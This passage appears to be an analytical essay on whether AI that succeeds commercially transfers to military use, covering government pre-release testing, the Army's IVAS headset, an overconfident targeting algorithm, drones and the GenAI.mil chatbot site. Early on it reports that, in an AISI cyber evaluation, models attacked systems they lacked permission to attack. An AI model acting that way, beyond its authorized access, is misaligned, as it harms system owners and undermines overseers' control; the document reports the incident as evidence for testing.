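Governments can demand more access than a nonprofit can, and in 2026 they became more involved both before and after release. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it in June. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and the companies were proposing ideas that would keep federal contracts coming.

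Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public description of how a safeguard works may help people defeat it. Keeping technical details confidential does little harm if officials publish the result, since people can understand that a model can carry out an attack without knowing the details. AISI, for example, told the public that two models had broken into its network, how often they succeeded and what had made it easier.

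Officials could repeat the A-12's problem if they keep the result secret too, especially when their own program depends on it. AISI is better placed because it doesn't build the models or lose its budget when one fails. American officials who buy AI, help design its safeguards and promote it abroad would have more reason to keep quiet about a poor result. Companies would also have a reason to please those officials.

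Government testing has so far brought some failures into the open. On 3 August AISI, a government tester, told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had attacked systems they did not have permission to attack during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had commercial reasons to say nothing, but it later disclosed that its model was responsible for two of the 19 events.

Open tests can also be less demanding than closed ones. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers of nuclear and military systems work to limits on acceptable risk, which elected officials and regulators helped to set, while AI companies largely choose their own. One of their examples is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Tests of AI rarely aim for that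 kind of assurance. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an evaluator needs about

3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

uses without a single failure. AISI's 12 runs were enough to establish that a model could break into a network, which is a different matter from showing that anyone could rely on it. But a formal standard helps only if officials enforce it, and the Army started Future Combat Systems with mostly unready technologies despite having one.

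### Who has a reason to publish

Competition gives AI companies a reason to hide evidence, even though it is supposed to keep them honest. Anthropic redacted METR's study to protect its lead over rivals. Public bodies such as AISI and GAO have nothing to sell, so they can publish results that a company would rather keep private. But government ownership doesn't guarantee openness, since the NSA left cryptographers guessing about its seeds for 26 years.

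Openness therefore doesn't depend on who funds the work. A government AGI project that let outsiders repeat its tests would deserve more trust than a private lab that only described its results. Most of the open evidence about frontier AI concerns models already on sale, or answers that anyone can verify. The claim that AI will soon automate AI research depends much more on what companies observe internally, and outsiders still see mainly the part of this evidence that companies allow them to see.

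## Whether commercial success carries over to military use

Outsiders can test a model thoroughly in ordinary conditions and still learn little about how it would perform in a war. Plummer makes this point against people who cite rapid business adoption as a reason for the Pentagon to hurry. In his view, commercial uptake shows only that AI is useful in predictable settings with plenty of data, where failure means lost time or revenue. He doubts that tools built for marketing analytics will transfer smoothly to fire control.

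His point would hold even if AI companies were completely honest, because the Army could buy a product that deserved its good reviews and still find that it didn't work at the front.

### What changes in a war

An enemy will try to make a military AI system fail. Plummer cites a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and advanced on an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin describes what seems to be the same test, and adds that marines also got past by holding up a small tree or somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. The software had learned to recognize how people normally move. Plummer slightly understates how much deception businesses face, since banks deal with fraud and email companies with spam. But most people who pay for AI use it on material that nobody has tampered with, such as their own code.

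War also cuts off data and connections. Frontier models run in data centers, so a soldier may lose all access to them if the enemy jams the radio link. A vehicle can carry its own model, but only one much smaller than the models businesses are buying.

Mistakes cost more as well. Suppose a right answer is worth B, a wrong one costs L, and nobody checks the answer before using it. The tool is worth using only if its accuracy is above

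p = L / (B + L)

If a wrong answer in an office costs twice what a right one saves, an AI tool needs to be right 67 percent of the time to break even. If a strike on the wrong target does 99 times as much harm as a correct strike does good, a targeting tool needs to be right 99 percent of the time. A model with 90 percent accuracy would therefore be well worth using in the office but unusable for targeting. Human checking can catch some of the errors, but it takes time that a unit under attack may not have.

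Plummer therefore wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon buys any AI system, with standard tests under deception, electronic warfare and cyberattack. An independent team would also have to try to break a system before it entered a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. These tests would delay updates, and frequent updates are one of the main advantages of commercial software. If a company updates its model every month or two, soldiers have to choose between an approved old version and a better, untested one.

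### The Army's HoloLens headset

The Army's attempt to turn a commercial headset into combat equipment failed. In November 2018, the Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). Microsoft started from HoloLens, a headset already on sale that displays digital images over the wearer's view. The military version added thermal and night-vision sensors, a radio, a body-worn computer and a link to the soldier's weapon sight. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it.

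Soldiers in a late 2019 trial wore HoloLens 2 headsets that had not been toughened for field use, Janes reported. In December 2020, the Pentagon approved the purchase of up to 10,000 headsets on condition that the Army fix the problems testers had found. In April 2022, the DoD Inspector General told the Army in *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) to define how much soldiers had to like the headset before testing it again. Otherwise, the inspector general warned, the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset soldiers might not want to use.

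The most important trial took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment, and soldiers used both sets of equipment on three firing ranges, by day and by night. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found that the company did better on its missions with the existing equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, dizziness or nausea. Soldiers also complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe.

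Three missions are a small sample. DOT&E said a year later that it could not determine how effective version 1.0 would be in combat, because the headsets didn't represent what the Army would eventually produce. C4ISRNet (2022) reported that the office's director had urged improvements in 2022 without calling the headset a failure. But the headset, which was meant to make soldiers more lethal, compared badly with the old equipment, and the redesigns did not save it.

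| Version | What the Army received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IVAS 1.0 | About 5,000 headsets | Soldiers did better with their existing equipment |
| IVAS 1.1 | About 5,000 headsets with a better night sensor | No operational test |
| IVAS 1.2 | More than 400 redesigned prototypes | Army canceled the operational test |
| Soldier Borne Mission Command, the successor | Early prototypes | In development in October 2026 |

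The program office tried IVAS 1.2 with soldiers in 2024, but DOT&E noted that these events weren't meant to reproduce realistic conditions. In April 2025 the Army let the defense startup Anduril take over Microsoft's contract. That same month, according to DOT&E, the Army canceled the planned operational test and stopped all further testing, production and fielding of IVAS.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the cost at $1.8 billion, about 8 percent of the original ceiling, and says that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*) that the last version, 1.2, had improved enough in reliability and low-light performance but cost too much to produce at scale. But GAO's July 2026 assessment, quoted in Army Times (2026), found that the redesign had not adequately dealt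 with poor low-light performance or the weight on soldiers' helmets.

The Army is still looking to consumer technology. It gave Anduril $159 million and the startup Rivet $195 million to develop the successor. *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025) reports that Anduril is working with Meta, the owner of Facebook. Rivet makes smart glasses instead of a helmet display and had delivered 70 prototypes by October, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026).

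IVAS supports Plummer, because a change of setting turned tolerable faults into serious ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that some users of civilian headsets report similar headaches and nausea. Someone wearing HoloLens in an office can take it off after half an hour, but a soldier who needs IVAS to see at night on a three-day mission can't. *IVAS*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, proposes using the headset to train mechanics and speed up repairs, which would put it back in conditions much like those HoloLens was designed for.

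GAO instead blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. It holds up commercial companies as the model to follow because they review a product's prospects at least every six months and make their largest investments only after a basic version has proved successful. The Army had soldiers try IVAS many times, but it bought thousands of headsets before fixing the problems they reported. Despite IVAS's commercial origin, the Army also became its only customer, because it had ordered a heavily modified version that no civilian would buy.

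HoloLens was an expensive device that sold mainly to businesses, and it was never a commercial success on the scale of ChatGPT. IVAS shows that a military product can fail even if it began as a commercial one, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the military adopts something that millions of people already use every day.

### A targeting algorithm that was sure of itself

Lin cites a target-recognition test in which an algorithm was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. The account comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, who is quoted in the Defense One story *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* dates the story to December 2021. Lin presents the test as a failure of Project Maven, the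 Pentagon's main program for analyzing drone and satellite images with AI, but the Defense One story describes only an experimental Air Force program and doesn't mention Maven. The attribution may be correct, but Simpson's quoted remarks don't support it.

The algorithm first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It did badly when a second sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson blamed the training data but still wanted the Air Force to pursue target recognition. Driverless car companies can fix a gap like this by collecting more pictures of pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers are much harder to get.

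The algorithm's false confidence is more dangerous than its low accuracy. A commander who required 80 percent confidence before a strike would have accepted the algorithm's answers, and about three in four of them would have been wrong. If the algorithm had reported 25 percent confidence, the commander could have ignored its answers.

Nobody had sold this algorithm to millions of customers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether commercial success is misleading. It was also a narrow program from 2021, and today's general models are trained on far more kinds of images. But the test illustrates Plummer's point about data, because a program can perform well under the conditions its developers expected and fail after a modest change that an enemy could easily cause.

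### Small drones and aircraft maintenance

Small drones moved from civilian to military use much more successfully. In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2025), a fellow at the Army War College describes how fighters from Myanmar to the Red Sea have turned cheap commercial drones into weapons. Ukraine could make about 4 million drones a year. According to Lin, Ukrainian forces also used inexpensive drones to find targets for artillery, so a drone could be useful without carrying a weapon.

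Mandle doesn't think any of this amounts to a revolution. He cites reports that small piloted drones destroyed only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles in Ukraine, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped. Russia built its own drone force, and both sides developed countermeasures, including jammers, interceptor drones and microphones on poles that listen for engines. His evidence seems to end around early 2025, and counting vehicles leaves out the soldiers whom drones killed or kept from moving. But a technology can be useful in a war without deciding it, and armies would be unlikely to make millions of drones that didn't work.

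The drones' low price probably helped them succeed where IVAS failed. A unit can lose a cheap drone, try another model the next week and tell the maker what went wrong, much as a commercial customer would. Soldiers who disliked IVAS could only fill in a survey and wait for the Army to redesign it.

Success in peacetime did not predict which drones would survive jamming, and adding AI makes deception a problem again. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

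Civilian methods transfer more easily to work that an enemy can't readily interfere with. The Air Force's system for predicting failures in aircraft parts does much the same job as an airline's, and neither has to find faults that someone is trying to conceal. Lin also describes a Pentagon tool that searches thousands of policy documents, which is ordinary office work apart from the subject.

### Chatbots at the Pentagon

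Military staff now use commercial language models on a large scale. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use a government version of Google's Gemini. The site had 1.7 million users, in a workforce of about 3 million, when it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials have given conflicting figures for how often people use GenAI.mil. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, his deputy James Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the site and about half a million seemed to use it almost daily (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). Michael had probably counted everyone who had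 ever logged in. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week, which is higher than Mazol's total (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Mazol may have been using an old count, since the Pentagon had already given the same total in August.

The growth rate is even less certain. Michael and Mazol said about 80,000 people had used generative AI at the Pentagon before GenAI.mil. In an earlier speech, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Michael put the number below 50,000. But SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* says about 700,000 people used NIPRGPT, the military's previous chatbot. If all 700,000 count, the number of users rose about 2.4-fold by August, compared with 21-fold from a base of 80,000.

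Half a million people using AI almost daily is still a sixth of the workforce, and most of them probably find it helpful. But their use is weaker evidence than Anthropic's sales, because GenAI.mil users don't pay for it, their superiors have pressed them to use it, and they can't buy a rival product for the same work if they dislike it.

The Pentagon has published very little about what users achieve with AI. Michael said AI could help finish a report to Congress in five hours of staff time instead of the usual 200, but he didn't say whether anyone had measured the time saved or checked the finished report for errors. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* notes that the department has disclosed no error rates or quality assessments. The department is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies have to submit, according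 to GAO. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* estimates that AI could raise output per hour across the department by up to 17 percent. This is a projection from other organizations' experience, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people can believe AI saves time when it doesn't.

Even office software took months to get through the Pentagon's approval process. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on 9 February, nearly seven months before anyone could use it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months of that time on security testing. Businesses can usually start using a new model on the day of its release.

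Michael said that GenAI.mil was for "the average employee", not for people fighting in Central Command. Plummer recommends AI for administration and analysis, so having many office users is consistent with his view.

### Planning strikes with AI

The military's use of AI in the 2026 war against Iran challenges Plummer more directly, but accounts of it conflict. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that Central Command used Claude to generate targets, whereas Michael said that a specialist group drew up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could help choose when to strike by combining weather information with the positions of friendly forces. Michael has an interest in making AI's role sound limited, since the public worries about machines choosing whom to kill, but he knows more about the process than most outsiders.

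*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, says the United States had never before carried out precision strikes at such a rate, and that AI "seemingly enabled" it. That inference is reasonable, but no comparison shows how many strikes the same staff could have planned without AI. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten to one, which leaves the Pentagon with fewer people to check whether strikes hit the right targets.

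In a controlled Air Force exercise, officers and AI tools each planned how a given set of aircraft should strike a given set of targets. The officers produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to a Breaking Defense story (2025) that ThreatBeat reposted. The AI was about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked.

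The time saved depends on how long it takes to find the bad plans. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing three. But the officer could stop at the first workable plan, and might find it within a few minutes. AI could therefore be very useful here even with a fairly high error rate, if experienced staff have time to check its plans and can recognize a bad one.

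### Why a general model might transfer more easily

A frontier model has an advantage over a product like IVAS because it doesn't have to succeed at everything. Suppose a product has to meet n requirements and has an independent chance p of meeting each one. The chance that it meets all of them is

p^n

A headset has to be comfortable, reliable, affordable, good in the dark and easy to shoot with. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement, it has only a 33 percent chance of meeting all five, and missing one may be enough to keep it out of use. If a general model has an 80 percent chance of being useful for each of five jobs, it will on average be useful for four, and the military can leave the fifth to people.

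The labs' improvements also tend to help with several jobs at once. A model that gets better at following long instructions may also get better at coding, translating and summarizing reports, and businesses have already paid for most of that progress. In Lin's article, defense entrepreneurs call AI an "architectural" technology, meaning one that organizes other equipment. He also cites Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, who compared AI to electricity, which mattered in war mainly through radios, radar and satellites rather than as a way to electrocute enemy soldiers. If AI follows that pattern, its failure in one weapon would be weak evidence about its total military value.

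GenAI.mil offers some support for this view. *The Department of Defense's Looming AI Winter* (Losito and Anderson, 2021) warned that military AI would disappoint because the Pentagon was developing it the way it developed tanks, even though the underlying technology was ready and on sale. The paper reported that operators gave discouraging answers when asked what AI had helped them do better. Five years later, the Pentagon had replaced what Mazol called its "homebrew" chatbots with the commercial ones on GenAI.mil, and use had risen quickly. At least for office work, general models carried over to military use once the Pentagon bought them nearly finished.

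But the assumption that the chances are independent favors general models too much, because a tendency to invent facts or a security flaw can affect every job at once. The military would therefore still have to test each use separately, however well the model does elsewhere.

Logistics is a promising use because much of it is scheduling. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines ammunition resupply for Army artillery and the planning of air operations. It concludes that suitable AI tools could make both faster and less labor-intensive. But an enemy can destroy the roads and supply records that such a tool relies on, so a plan that would work for a delivery company could fail within hours.

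Cyber operations resemble commercial work even more closely, since armies and businesses run much of the same software. When commercial models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, the task was close to a real military one. The simulated network had no one watching for intruders, as a military target probably would. Even so, the test was much closer to military use than wearing a HoloLens in an office is to wearing one in an infantry company at night.

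Intelligence analysis also has a lot in common with commercial research. Analysts read, translate and compare documents, and they can often check a model's answer against its source before anyone acts on it. But foreign agencies plant false documents, and analysts work on classified networks. Michael said that ordinary commercial clouds can't serve those networks, so the Pentagon needs specialized ones that are cut off from other systems. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure. Until it has more computing power, analysts may not be able to use the best commercial models as freely as businesses do.

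A model's commercial success can also help the enemy. A foreign army could pay for access to a public model and find out which disguises or forged reports fool it. The Pentagon could make this harder by keeping its own version secret, but then fewer outsiders could find that version's faults before the enemy did.
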